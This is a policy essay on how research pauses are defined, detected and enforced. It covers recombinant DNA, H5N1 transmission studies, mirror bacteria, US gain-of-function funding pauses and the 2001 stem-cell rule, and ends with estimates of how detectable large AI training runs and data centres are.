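A ban on nuclear tests can be defined by the explosion, which is the same physical event whatever its designers hope to learn from it. Biologists who wanted to stop dangerous experiments had no comparable event to ban, because a dangerous experiment may use the same bench, bacteria and techniques as a harmless one. A rule can instead identify dangerous experiments by their materials, their procedure, or the result that the experimenter can expect.

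### Materials, procedures and expected results

A rule about materials is the easiest to apply. When influenza researchers paused part of their work in January 2012, they promised, among other things, not to experiment with certain live viruses already shown to spread between ferrets. Whether a laboratory keeps that promise depends on which viruses it uses. But such a rule covers only dangers that somebody has already recognised.

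A rule can also define an experiment by what the researchers do. In 1975 the scientists who met at Asilomar, in California, advised against growing more than 10 litres of culture with recombinant (spliced) DNA that could make harmful products. Volume is easy to measure, but two batches of six litres would also comply if each counted as a separate experiment.

The US government now decides which biological research to restrict mainly by its expected results. ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026), from the preparedness office of the US health department, bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Gain of function means giving an organism new or stronger abilities. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Life Sciences Research* page, the bar applies to work that could seriously harm society and that "seeks, achieves, or has substantial risk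 of achieving" one of seven outcomes. These include making a biological agent more transmissible and changing the range of species it infects. Earlier US rules worked mainly from lists, whereas the new one can apply to any biological agent, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026).

The terms in that definition require different kinds of evidence. "Seeks" depends on the researchers' intentions, and "achieves" depends on the results, which the researchers themselves may learn only at the end. "Substantial risk" requires a forecast, about which specialists can disagree in good faith. Judging expected results therefore takes a committee, whereas a technician can apply a rule about materials, so the policy sends doubtful projects to a review body at the institution and then to an independent one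 outside it.

### The Berg letter and Asilomar

*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in July 1974, combined all these methods. Its requests involved plasmids, small rings of DNA that a bacterium copies separately from its main chromosome and that can carry foreign genes into the cell. It asked scientists to put off building new plasmids that might make bacteria resistant to antibiotics or able to produce toxins, if the strain did not already have that trait. Whether an experiment fell under this request depended on what it might produce. The paper also asked scientists not to join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other DNA that copies itself. Because this request was defined by material and procedure, it covered even harmless combinations.

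The signatories treated animal DNA more leniently. They wrote that plans to link it to bacterial DNA "should be carefully weighed", because many animal cells contain sequences that also occur in tumour viruses. They did not ask anyone to defer this work. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place. The pause was to last until scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. The signatories also called for an international meeting early the next year, which set a date for reconsidering the pause.

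About 150 scientists came to that meeting, at Asilomar in February 1975, and decided that most of the work should go ahead with suitable containment. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment, for minimal, low, moderate and high risk. At the lowest level, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat or smoke at work. At the highest, they passed through air locks, showered on the way out, and filtered or burned the exhaust air. The more important barriers were biological. Researchers were to use bacteria and plasmids too weak to multiply outside the laboratory.

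Most of the experiments in the 1974 letter became permissible under these conditions, while the meeting added some new ones to the deferred list:

| Experiment | 1974 letter | 1975 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Joining animal-virus DNA to bacterial DNA | Defer | Moderate-risk containment, usually with weakened bacteria |
| Giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance | Defer | Moderate or high-risk containment if the bacteria cause human disease |
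| Copying toxin genes in bacteria | Defer, if new to the strain | Defer |
| Joining animal DNA to bacterial DNA | Weigh carefully | Low or moderate-risk containment, depending on the animal |
| Copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes | Not singled out | Defer |
| Growing more than 10 litres of culture with potentially harmful products | Not mentioned | Defer |

The deferral had lasted seven months, far too short to measure the hazards. Berg and colleagues wrote that scientists knew little about how well laboratory bacteria survive outdoors, and even less about whether foreign DNA would help or hinder them. The pause ended because containment looked achievable, although some of the weakened bacteria were still under development. Berg and colleagues therefore called their risk ratings interim and expected later scientists to raise or lower them. In the following years regulators mostly lowered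 them, as the feared harms did not appear.

### The bird flu pause of 2012

H5N1 bird flu can kill people but has not evolved to pass reliably from one person to another. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta in September 2011 that his team had made the virus contagious between mammals in the laboratory. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached much the same conclusion with a different experiment. That December the US government, on the advice of its biosecurity board, recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* delete key details from the two papers before publishing them.

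On 20 January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day pause. It covered research on highly pathogenic H5N1 "leading to the generation of viruses that are more transmissible in mammals", and experiments on viruses that already spread between ferrets. It did not cover publication, or the same work on another kind of bird flu. According to CIDRAP News' *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012), Fouchier acknowledged that he and his colleagues had worried that a government might stop the research. Anthony Fauci, whose institute had sponsored both studies, thought 60 days was a reasonable start and said researchers feared an open-ended halt. Michael Osterholm, a member of the biosecurity board, welcomed the pause but doubted that anyone could agree on an international plan so quickly.

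The pause on H5N1 transmission research lasted just over a year. In October 2012, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* (2012) that some countries had already met the conditions for resuming and others were close. Forty researchers declared the pause over the following January. In their letter, *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2013), they said they were ending it because they had explained the work's benefits and safety measures, the World Health Organization had issued biosafety recommendations, and authorities in several countries had reviewed their rules. They added that the virus continued to evolve in nature, so waiting also had risks.

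The letter told scientists not to restart work where governments had not yet decided on conditions. This covered the United States and any American-funded work abroad, so from then on permission to do the same kind of experiment could depend on who funded it. CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) reported that Fouchier expected to resume within weeks the part of his work that American money did not support, while Kawaoka had to wait for the US government's decision.

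Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a critic of the flu research, called the end of the pause "premature and irresponsible" because no independent body had weighed the risks against the benefits. An editorial in *Nature* also regretted the lack of such an analysis, though it said the year had brought closer scrutiny of the supposed benefits. The criticism seems fair. The signatories had aimed to explain their work and give governments time, and they could do both without anyone else finding the risk acceptable. The scientists at Asilomar had at least proposed new safeguards. The flu researchers thought future work could appropriately be done at an enhanced version of biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels, and laboratories with that rating had already produced the two disputed viruses.

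### Stopping short of mirror bacteria

The DNA and flu researchers paused experiments that they could already do. In December 2024, by contrast, 38 researchers from ten countries asked scientists never to create mirror bacteria, which nobody was close to being able to make. Many biological molecules have left-handed and right-handed forms that are mirror images of each other, and living things overwhelmingly use only one of the two. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses and predators that limit natural bacteria might leave it alone. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a commentary from the National University of Singapore, several members of the group had once hoped to make such organisms themselves. In 2024 they estimated that the capability was at least a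 decade away.

Mirror molecules break down slowly in the body, which makes them useful as medicines. More than 20 approved drugs contain at least one mirror-image amino acid, a building block of proteins. A ban on all mirror chemistry would also stop work on such medicines, but a ban on only a finished mirror bacterium might not apply until researchers were a few weeks from the last step.

Calls for restraint differ on how much research should stop. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, members of the group asked colleagues not to pursue "work that could result in" mirror bacteria, which, read broadly, includes research many steps before the bacteria themselves. The statement from a 2025 conference held in memory of Asilomar, quoted in The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, says only that mirror life "should not be created" unless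 research convincingly shows that it would pose no severe risk. That condition may be impossible to meet, because nobody can confirm some of the risks, such as whether mirror bacteria would outcompete natural ones, without making the bacteria.

One possible place to draw an earlier line is the mirror ribosome. A ribosome is the part of a cell that builds proteins, and a mirror version could produce many of the other parts that a mirror cell needs. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) reports on a workshop in September 2025 at which the biochemist Andrew Ellington suggested that creating one might be a red line, because it could open a path to a system that copies itself. Other participants expected serious technical hurdles between the ribosome and a living cell, or thought it too early to choose measures at all. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror molecules,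 says in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science", and he and others think a broad moratorium on early-stage research premature. Zhu's own work would be among the first affected by a moratorium, but he also knows better than most how hard the steps to a mirror organism are.

The disagreement is mostly about how long it would take to get from a mirror ribosome to a mirror cell. Banning an earlier step works as a safeguard only if the remaining work takes longer than outsiders need to notice and respond. If the remaining work would take ten years, a ban on the ribosome gives up useful research for a margin that nobody needs, but if it would take one year, a ban at that step may be too late. Nobody knows how long it would take, and the time can shrink while the debate continues. In March 2026 the UN's scientific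 advisory board noted, in a passage quoted by BBC Science Focus, that laboratories had already built several mirror parts, including enzymes that copy mirrored genetic material. The same year a team at the University of Minnesota assembled a cell-like system of ordinary handedness from non-living chemicals, and it grew and divided for a few generations.

As of October 2026, no binding worldwide ban on creating mirror organisms exists. UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a precautionary global moratorium. The US policy of July counts creating them as dangerous gain-of-function research, but this only denies the work federal money. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a report for the research institute RAND, that American policymakers should start on legislation and treaties now because these take so long.

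### How outsiders learn of an experiment

Distant instruments cannot detect a bench experiment, so outsiders learn of it from people. In the early 1970s Berg had given up a plan to put genes from a tumour virus into bacteria. According to Time's *Doomsday*, he was shocked to find that some of the scientists requesting plasmids intended to do the same. Their requests revealed the experiments before they began. Companies that make DNA to order can now learn of planned experiments in the same way, and the Singapore commentary recommends screening their orders.

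Reviewers and editors usually see an experiment too late to stop it. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, the US government had funded the bird flu experiments, but the biosecurity board examined them only when the editors of both journals requested a review, after the two teams had already made the viruses and submitted their papers.

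The case of He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, shows how much colleagues can know without the public finding out. He altered a gene in human embryos, hoping to make the children resistant to HIV. Twin girls, the first gene-edited babies, were born in autumn 2018. No formal moratorium covered the work, but China's health ministry had barred the genetic manipulation of embryos for reproduction in 2003. The organisers of an international summit had also declared in 2015 that it would be irresponsible to go ahead before scientists had resolved the safety questions and society had reached a broad consensus.

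Several American scientists knew of He Jiankui's plans, and some tried to talk him out of them. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate in Massachusetts, learned of the pregnancy from an email in April 2018, as the Associated Press later reported. Mello replied that he disapproved and would rather not hear more. The news broke on 25 November, when *MIT Technology Review* reported on documents in a Chinese register of clinical trials, where the project had appeared only that month. The Associated Press, which had already interviewed He Jiankui, published its account of the births within hours, and he released his own videos.

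None of these scientists had trouble noticing the experiment or understanding what it was. They just didn't raise a public alarm, and it was not obvious where they should have raised one. Detection through colleagues therefore has one more factor than detection by instruments:

P(detection) = P(someone learns) × P(recognises) × P(reports)

Raising the alarm in April would have been too late to prevent the pregnancy with the twins, but it might have prevented a second pregnancy, which was still at an early stage in November and led to a third child. The law did not prevent the experiment, though a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for it in December 2019.

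He Jiankui also wanted the world to know about his work eventually, whereas someone who wants a weapon would keep it secret. From the 1970s the Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme with tens of thousands of employees, in breach of a convention it had signed, which provided for no inspectors. Western governments began to grasp the programme's scale only after one of its directors defected in 1989. The people who knew about it all had strong reasons to keep quiet, although there were so many of them that the chance of one talking ought to have been high.

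### Permitted steps and unforeseen results

An experiment is easier to divide into parts than an explosion, because biologists routinely build on each other's partial results. One team can make a mirror enzyme while another works out how to assemble an artificial cell of ordinary handedness. Each has a legitimate reason for its work, and they may do so without ever having met. A rule applied to each project separately will forbid nothing until someone combines the results.

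"Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules", the 1974 letter, asked researchers to defer putting new combinations of antibiotic resistance in a plasmid, even where each resistance was already familiar. This addressed the risk of combining familiar traits, but only for a combination that could be named in advance.

A rule about expected results can also let through a large total risk in small portions. Suppose that a reviewer approves any project with no more than a 3 percent chance of producing a forbidden organism, and that 20 teams each propose one at exactly that limit. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them produces such an organism is

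1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.46

or nearly one in two. Every one of the 20 approvals may have been reasonable.

Experiments sometimes produce dangerous results that nobody intended. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive vaccine to control mice reported that they had produced a mousepox virus that killed even some vaccinated animals. A rule against seeking such a result would not have applied to them, and a rule against achieving it would have applied only after they had made the virus. Only a rule against work with a substantial risk of such a result could have stopped them in time, and a reviewer would have had to foresee the danger when the researchers did not.

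### Destroyed samples and published methods

A laboratory can destroy its samples, but what its staff have learned is harder to get rid of, and impossible once they publish it. In March 2012, during the bird flu pause, the biosecurity board reversed its advice and supported publication, although six of its 18 members voted against publishing certain details of Fouchier's study. *Nature* printed Kawaoka's full paper in May and *Science* printed Fouchier's in June. Anyone with a subscription could then read how two teams had made the viruses, while flu researchers were still refraining from making more.

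Even a destroyed organism can be recreated if someone has kept the information needed to make it. The 2026 US policy treats this as possible, since its seven outcomes include "generating or reconstituting an eradicated or extinct biological agent".

An escaped organism is the worst case because it copies itself. Asilomar's weakened bacteria addressed this problem because they would die out if they escaped. There may be no such remedy for a robust mirror bacterium. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026), RAND's summary of its report, refers to irreversible harm, and the full report treats countermeasures only as a limited fallback.

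A paused laboratory, by contrast, can restart quickly because it keeps its staff, freezers and equipment, as Fouchier's plan to resume within weeks suggests. A long pause doesn't lengthen this breakout time much unless people leave for other work.

### Pauses without inspectors

Despite these difficulties, scientists have twice paused laboratory work without any inspectors. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that the voluntary moratorium of 1974 was "universally observed", although many scientists had protested. The flu pause lasted six times as long as planned, and there is no sign that any signatory broke it.

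It is hard to establish that a pause was "universally observed" when the work leaves no outside trace, because an unreported breach would look the same as compliance. But a scientist would have gained little from a secret breach. Researchers do such experiments largely for credit, which they get by publishing, and publishing in 1974 would have meant admitting to colleagues and editors that they had ignored the request. The research communities were also small, so rivals knew one another and could see that the others had stopped. Members of the committee behind the Berg letter had developed much of the technique, and the flu researchers said that only a limited number of countries did transmission studies.

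Both groups also gave up little, since they stopped only a narrow set of experiments, kept the rest of their work going, and expected to resume soon. They had reason to fear that governments would impose stricter limits if they did nothing. The people who paused their work also had a large say in when the pause ended, which made it easier to join and, as Ebright's complaint shows, harder for outsiders to trust.

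These conditions weaken as a technique spreads. He Jiankui was a scientist trying to make his reputation, and the disapproval of distinguished colleagues did not stop him. A company that keeps its methods secret, or a government that wants a weapon, depends even less on publishing in journals. In its brief on mirror life, the UN's advisory board warned that further progress could make such an organism cheaper and simpler to build, so a wider range of people might try. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity specialist at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told The Biologist that he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not already put a moratorium in place. He has a point about timing, since a voluntary halt is easiest to arrange while few people are able to break it.

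## Research funding as the object of a pause

A voluntary halt needs the consent of everyone able to do the work, but a government that funds the work can act alone by withholding the money. The United States did this with gain-of-function research on pathogens in October 2014 and again in May 2025.

A funding pause binds only the officials who hand out the money, so the experiments themselves stay lawful. But breaches are much easier for the funder to detect, because only a payment can break the rule and the funder can find all its payments in its own accounts.

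The accounts don't show what happens in the laboratory, though. A scientist can take a grant for permitted work and spend part of it on barred work. To catch this, the funder needs reports, visits or informants, as any other outsider would. Even afterwards, it may not find out what work it paid for. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had paid for research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. The Economist's *America has slashed funding for biomedical science abroad* recounts that after the covid pandemic the institute refused to co-operate with its American partner, and investigators could not retrieve the records.

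### The funding pause of 2014

The first funding pause followed accidents earlier that year in federal laboratories. It covered projects that might reasonably be expected to make any influenza, SARS or MERS virus more harmful to mammals, or better at spreading among them, by the respiratory route. In answers to researchers' questions that November, the U.S. Government listed work that could continue. Scientists could study single genes as long as they made no virus able to infect and multiply. They could also run computer models and track flu viruses circulating in nature.

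NIH first identified 18 projects that might fall under the pause and wrote to the scientists in charge, asking them to assess whether the rule applied to their experiments. The government stopped all work that met the definition if it was funded by a contract, under which the government orders a particular piece of research. It asked only for a voluntary pause in work funded by a grant, which supports a project that the scientist has proposed.

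That request was stronger than it sounds, because a scientist who ignored it would soon have needed grant money that was subject to the pause. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) shows that the pause also covered "continuation funding", the later instalments of a grant.

Some of the orders applied to research that few people would call dangerous. KBIA (2014) reported that Stacey Schultz-Cherry, a flu researcher at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, complained that her order covered projects that included surveillance of circulating viruses. The government said a few weeks later that it had not meant to stop surveillance in general. Other researchers were worried about MERS, a severe lung disease that was infecting people at the time, and wanted a small animal in which to study it. Ordinary mice don't catch MERS. One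 solution is to adapt the virus to mice, but an adapted virus is more harmful to a mammal, so it met the definition.

The head of a funding agency could grant an exception by stating in writing that the research was urgently necessary for public health or national security. Two months into the pause, NIH told NPR (2014) that it had excepted two flu studies and all five studies that used a mouse model for MERS. If all seven were among the original 18 projects, the exceptions freed more than a third of them. The number of paused projects changed as NIH talked to the scientists, and Discover's *NIH to Resume Funding Controversial 'Gain-of-Function' Research* later reported that 21 had been cut off from funding.

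The government planned to spend six months weighing the risks and benefits and three months writing a new policy. The bird flu researcher Ron Fouchier told NPR that putting numbers on the risks and benefits would be "close to impossible" and that the answer would remain somebody's judgement. The pause lasted three years and two months. Under its terms, it would end when a policy was adopted, with no expiry date, so the government could take as long as it liked.

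The funding pause ended on 19 December 2017, when the US health department introduced a review of proposals involving "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens" before NIH decides whether to fund them. A potential pandemic pathogen was one likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and likely to make many of them seriously ill or kill them. "Enhanced" meant that someone had increased its ability to spread or to cause disease. The review therefore wasn't limited to the three kinds of virus in the pause, but it required a higher level of danger. A MERS virus adapted to mice, for instance, would not obviously be a greater threat to people.

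### The order of May 2025

President Trump stopped the funding again on 5 May 2025. His executive order, published as the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), accused the Biden administration of allowing dangerous gain-of-function research with too little oversight. But the Biden administration had written a new oversight policy, due to take effect the next day. Universities had already prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

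The order ended federal money for such research in "countries of concern" and in foreign countries with inadequate oversight. Elsewhere, including in the United States, it suspended the money until a new policy was ready. NIH's *Implementation Update* (June 2025) described how the agency would do this. The University of Maine told its researchers that NIH was also applying the order to "unfunded collaborations". The agency required everyone with an NIH award to review their ongoing work.

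Unlike the 2014 pause, which named three kinds of virus, the 2025 suspension had no such list. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that 40 projects stopped in 2025 and that about half of them concerned tuberculosis, a disease that spreads slowly and that doctors can treat. Some antibody studies also stopped. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, told the feature's writers that the policy that followed could prove either too lax or too strict in practice.

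Trump's order gave officials until early September 2025, 120 days, to write that policy. They published it more than ten months late, on 20 July 2026, as the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It lists seven barred outcomes and replaces the temporary suspension of funding with a lasting refusal to pay. An independent body reviews doubtful projects, which should normally take no more than 90 days.

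But the suspension did not end when the policy appeared. NIH announced in a notice of 28 July, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that flagged projects would stay paused until it had set its own requirements. The review body was due by mid-October. The policy sets the deadline for the agencies' guidance at 120 days in one passage and 180 in another, which means 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. A scientist whose project NIH flagged in mid-2025 had therefore waited more than a year without anyone deciding that the work was dangerous.

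The policy also uses federal money to find out about work that other people pay for. A university that accepts federal money for biology has to check all its biological research against the definition, and report privately funded work of the risky kind once a year. Scientists applying for federal money have to state in writing whether their proposal meets the definition. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that it does not. If it picks them at random, a scientist who makes one false statement has a one in four chance of an audit, and one who makes three has a chance of

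1 − 0.75³ ≈ 0.58

A researcher who violates the policy can lose current federal grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years, and the government may also hold the university responsible. A cautious university may well stop permitted work too. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research.

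The policy still binds only those who take or seek federal money. According to its first footnote, stopping the experiments at every American organisation would require a new law.

### The stem-cell rule of 2001

A funding rule governs which money a laboratory can use for which work, and scientists can often rearrange their accounts. The rule on human embryonic stem cells that President George W. Bush announced on 9 August 2001 is the hardest case for anyone who hopes to stop research by restricting its funding. These cells can develop into any tissue of the body. Scientists obtain them by taking apart an embryo a few days old, which destroys it. The cells then keep dividing in the laboratory as a "line", and one line can supply many laboratories for years.

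Congress had barred federal money for research that destroys embryos since the mid-1990s. President Bush agreed to fund work on existing embryonic stem cell lines, whose embryos had already been destroyed, but not on any line that scientists began after 9 p.m. Washington time on August 9, 2001. He wanted to avoid encouraging the destruction of more embryos. The rule had no end date, so it was not strictly a pause. President Obama revoked it in March 2009.

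A stem cell line derived on 8 August 2001 could look the same under a microscope as one derived on 10 August, and only the paperwork showed which of them a federal grant could support. The cutoff date was easy to check, but it gave scientists a strong reason to look for other money. Bush had spoken of more than 60 existing lines, but only about 20 ever became available. These had grown in contact with mouse cells, which made them less attractive for treating patients. In 2004 Douglas Melton's group at Harvard announced 17 new lines, which it had made with private money and offered to other researchers.

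Laboratories could work with both old and new cell lines if they charged none of the barred work to a federal grant. Many did more than the accounting rules required and bought a second microscope, incubator and freezer, sometimes for a separate room, so that no auditor could find federal equipment in use on the new lines.

The arithmetic is simple. Let B be the cost of the barred work, d the extra cost of keeping it separate, and O the money from other sources that the laboratory can move to it. The work can continue if

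O ≥ B + d

Suppose a laboratory receives $1 million a year from the government and $300,000 from a charity. The barred project costs $200,000 a year, plus $50,000 for separate equipment. The laboratory can put the charity's money into the barred project and ask the government to pay for the permitted work the charity used to support. The government then spends as much as before, its accounts are in order, and the barred project continues. If the project cost $400,000, the laboratory would have to find a new donor or drop the project.

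Separation slowed research. The economists Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern later estimated that American output of embryonic stem-cell research fell 35 to 40 percent below what they would otherwise have expected, with most of the shortfall between 2001 and 2003. Elite American universities, and Americans who worked with foreign partners, led the recovery. This fits the inequality, since rich universities have more money from other sources and can better afford duplicate equipment.

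Bush's rule kept federal money away from new embryonic stem cell lines, as he had promised, but it did not stop scientists from destroying embryos to make them.

### Restarting after the money stops

An official can easily restart a grant, but the laboratory may no longer be able to resume the research. Grants pay for junior scientists' salaries and the upkeep of laboratory animals, neither of which can be put off for long. Laboratories kept their staff and freezers during the voluntary bird flu pause of 2012, but they can lose both in a funding pause.

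The losses from the 2014 pause are only loosely documented. When it ended, projects had to pass the new review before proceeding, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. Discover noted that some of the research was out of date by then. NIH's wider cuts since 2025 are better documented. They were unrelated to dangerous pathogens, but they show what happens when payments stop partway through a project.

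NIH stopped funding a Pittsburgh study of Alzheimer's disease among Black Americans in its fifth and final year. CBS News' *Scientists are fighting for their halted funds* reports that more than $8 million had been spent on it. Participants had taken memory tests for years and will not learn whether their brain tests showed signs of trouble. At Emory University in Atlanta, NIH stopped funding a five-year study of discrimination and the brain after two years, when it had enrolled 66 of the 220 people it needed. The margin of error on an average is about 1.8 times as wide with the smaller group, which may be too wide to answer the study's question. The lead researcher is looking for another $2.3 million to finish.

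A temporary suspension of funding can delay research for longer than the suspension lasts. In May 2025 NIH barred American universities from passing grant money to partners abroad in the established way, and projects waiting for their next yearly instalment stopped until the following spring. Paolo Decuzzi, a biomedical engineer in Genoa, estimates that this delayed one of his projects, a device for cancer patients, by as much as two years.

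Slow recovery can help a pause hold, because a laboratory that has lost its staff has a longer breakout time. But the delay affects only laboratories that depended on the paused funding. A rival with other funding keeps its team and can hire the people who lost their jobs.

### When stopping the money stops the work

Whether a funding pause actually stops research depends mostly on how much of the field's money comes from one funder. NIH is in a strong position. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) describes it as the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, and it awarded nearly $35 billion in grants in the year to September 2024. Its decisions can also affect work abroad that US law cannot forbid. Fouchier works in the Netherlands, yet his approved proposals for bird flu studies went on hold during the 2014 pause, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding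 Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. But this influence is limited to work that American money supports, and Fouchier had earlier planned to resume the rest. Private companies pay for most frontier AI work, so withholding government research grants would stop much less of it.

The effect of a funding pause also depends on whether other funders replace the money. In November 2004, more than three years after Bush's speech, California voters approved $3 billion in state bonds for stem-cell research, largely because the federal government would not pay for the new lines. New funders need time to organise, so a short pause may stop more of the work, in proportion to its length, than a long one. They also need a motive. Patients' families and a state with a large biotechnology industry had good reasons to pay for stem-cell research. Few charities would want to be associated with making a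 flu virus more contagious, though a military laboratory might be willing.

The third condition is that the work must be expensive, because small sums are easy to replace. A university can afford a second incubator but not a particle accelerator. In 1993 the US Congress stopped paying for the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant accelerator under construction in Texas, after spending about $2 billion. Nobody else would pay the remaining billions, and builders abandoned the tunnel after digging some 23 kilometres. Congress ended the project without making particle physics illegal. Yet the field carried on in Europe, where other governments paid for the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, and many American physicists went to work there.

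## Whether a training run can be detected

A nuclear explosion shakes the ground far beyond the test site and may leak gases that reveal its origin. A training run gives off heat, but so does any other work on the same chips. Outsiders can look for buildings, power supplies and cooling equipment that could support a run, but they cannot see the run itself.

Detecting a training run means finding the data centre and establishing that it is training a model. *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, a paper on ten ways to detect cheating, treats unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training as separate violations. Outsiders will almost certainly notice a data centre that uses as much power as a city, but it looks the same in a photograph whether its chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. Telling the two uses apart requires access to the building or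 its chips. A small site may escape notice, so detection from a distance depends mainly on how large a building a forbidden run needs.

### How long a run takes

The formula for the size of a run, rearranged, gives the time t that n chips need to perform C FLOP:

t = C / (n × r × u)

Suppose that each chip has a peak speed r of 10^15 FLOP a second and reaches 40 percent of it, so that u is 0.4. A 2025 estimate put the training of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. On 100,000 chips, such a run takes

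t = 5 × 10^26 / (10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds

or about 145 days. The chips would draw roughly 100 megawatts (MW), though the figure depends on what one counts. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, give 70 MW for the chips alone and about 150 MW with the rest of the servers and the network. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the total at about 130 MW.

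With fewer chips, the same run takes proportionally longer:

| Chips | Approximate power | Run of 10^24 FLOP | Run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 145 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 40 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10 months | 400 years |
| 16 | 0.016 MW | 5 years | 2,500 years |

How easily a training run can be detected depends on where the compute threshold is set. Repeating Grok 4's training within a year or two would take tens of thousands of chips, while a run of 10^24 FLOP would take only about a hundred.

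The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows at most 16 chips outside monitored sites, the number in the last row. These chips would need about five years to reach the treaty's upper limit of 10^24 FLOP, but only 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, the point at which training runs start to need approval.

A company with competitors would not choose a four-year run, because a rival that started later with better chips and methods would finish first. A pause that also stopped new chips and research would remove most of the later starter's advantage, so a patient government might accept a run that long.

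The times in the table are approximate, partly because an H100's speed depends on how many digits it keeps in each calculation. The figure of 10^15 is for 16-bit numbers. Most frontier runs use 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, and an H100 handles those about twice as fast. At the same utilisation, that would roughly halve the times.

### Finding the largest sites

Epoch AI, a research institute, keeps a public list of large AI data centres. It finds leads in company announcements, news reports and social media, then looks at satellite images. Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with visible fans around the building or on its roof, rows of diesel backup generators beside it, and a substation connecting it to the grid. Diesel engines pollute the air, so American sites normally need air-quality permits, which local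 governments often publish.

Sometimes a rough location is enough to find a data centre. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognised the data centres on it because the buildings looked like Amazon's in Indiana.

Epoch AI's researchers also use the fans to estimate how much computing a site can do. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document gave almost exactly the same figure. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and calculated 1.5 GW, an unrealistic amount for a building of that size. Epoch AI believes about 80 percent of its power estimates fall within a factor of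 1.4 of the true value.

An outsider who knows a site's power can estimate how many chips it has and therefore how much it could compute. At 40 percent utilisation, a site with 100,000 chips can perform about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day. But the outsider can't tell from this what the site actually computed. Epoch AI sometimes doesn't know which company uses a site, because rental agreements are often secret.

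The largest sites have grown far beyond 100 MW. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, used by Anthropic, as the largest. Its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 MW, more than the roughly 800 MW that the city of San Diego uses on average. Microsoft plans to expand its Fairwater site in Wisconsin to 2,263 MW by 2028. Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to Musk's SpaceXAI, uses slightly less power than New Carlisle but has more computing capacity, about 1.11 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's count. The largest site in September 2024 had 100,000, and the record for computing capacity has doubled about every seven months since August 2024.

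This growth makes large sites easier to notice but leaves less time to respond to a run. Colossus 2 could finish a run of Grok 4's size in about 13 days if the whole site worked on it, or in less than a week with 8-bit numbers. OpenAI's whole fleet, which is spread across many sites, grew from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. That growth would have cut the time the fleet needed for such a run from about 140 days to about nine.

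Nine days would in principle be long enough to interrupt a run, but inspectors might easily spend that long arranging a visit.

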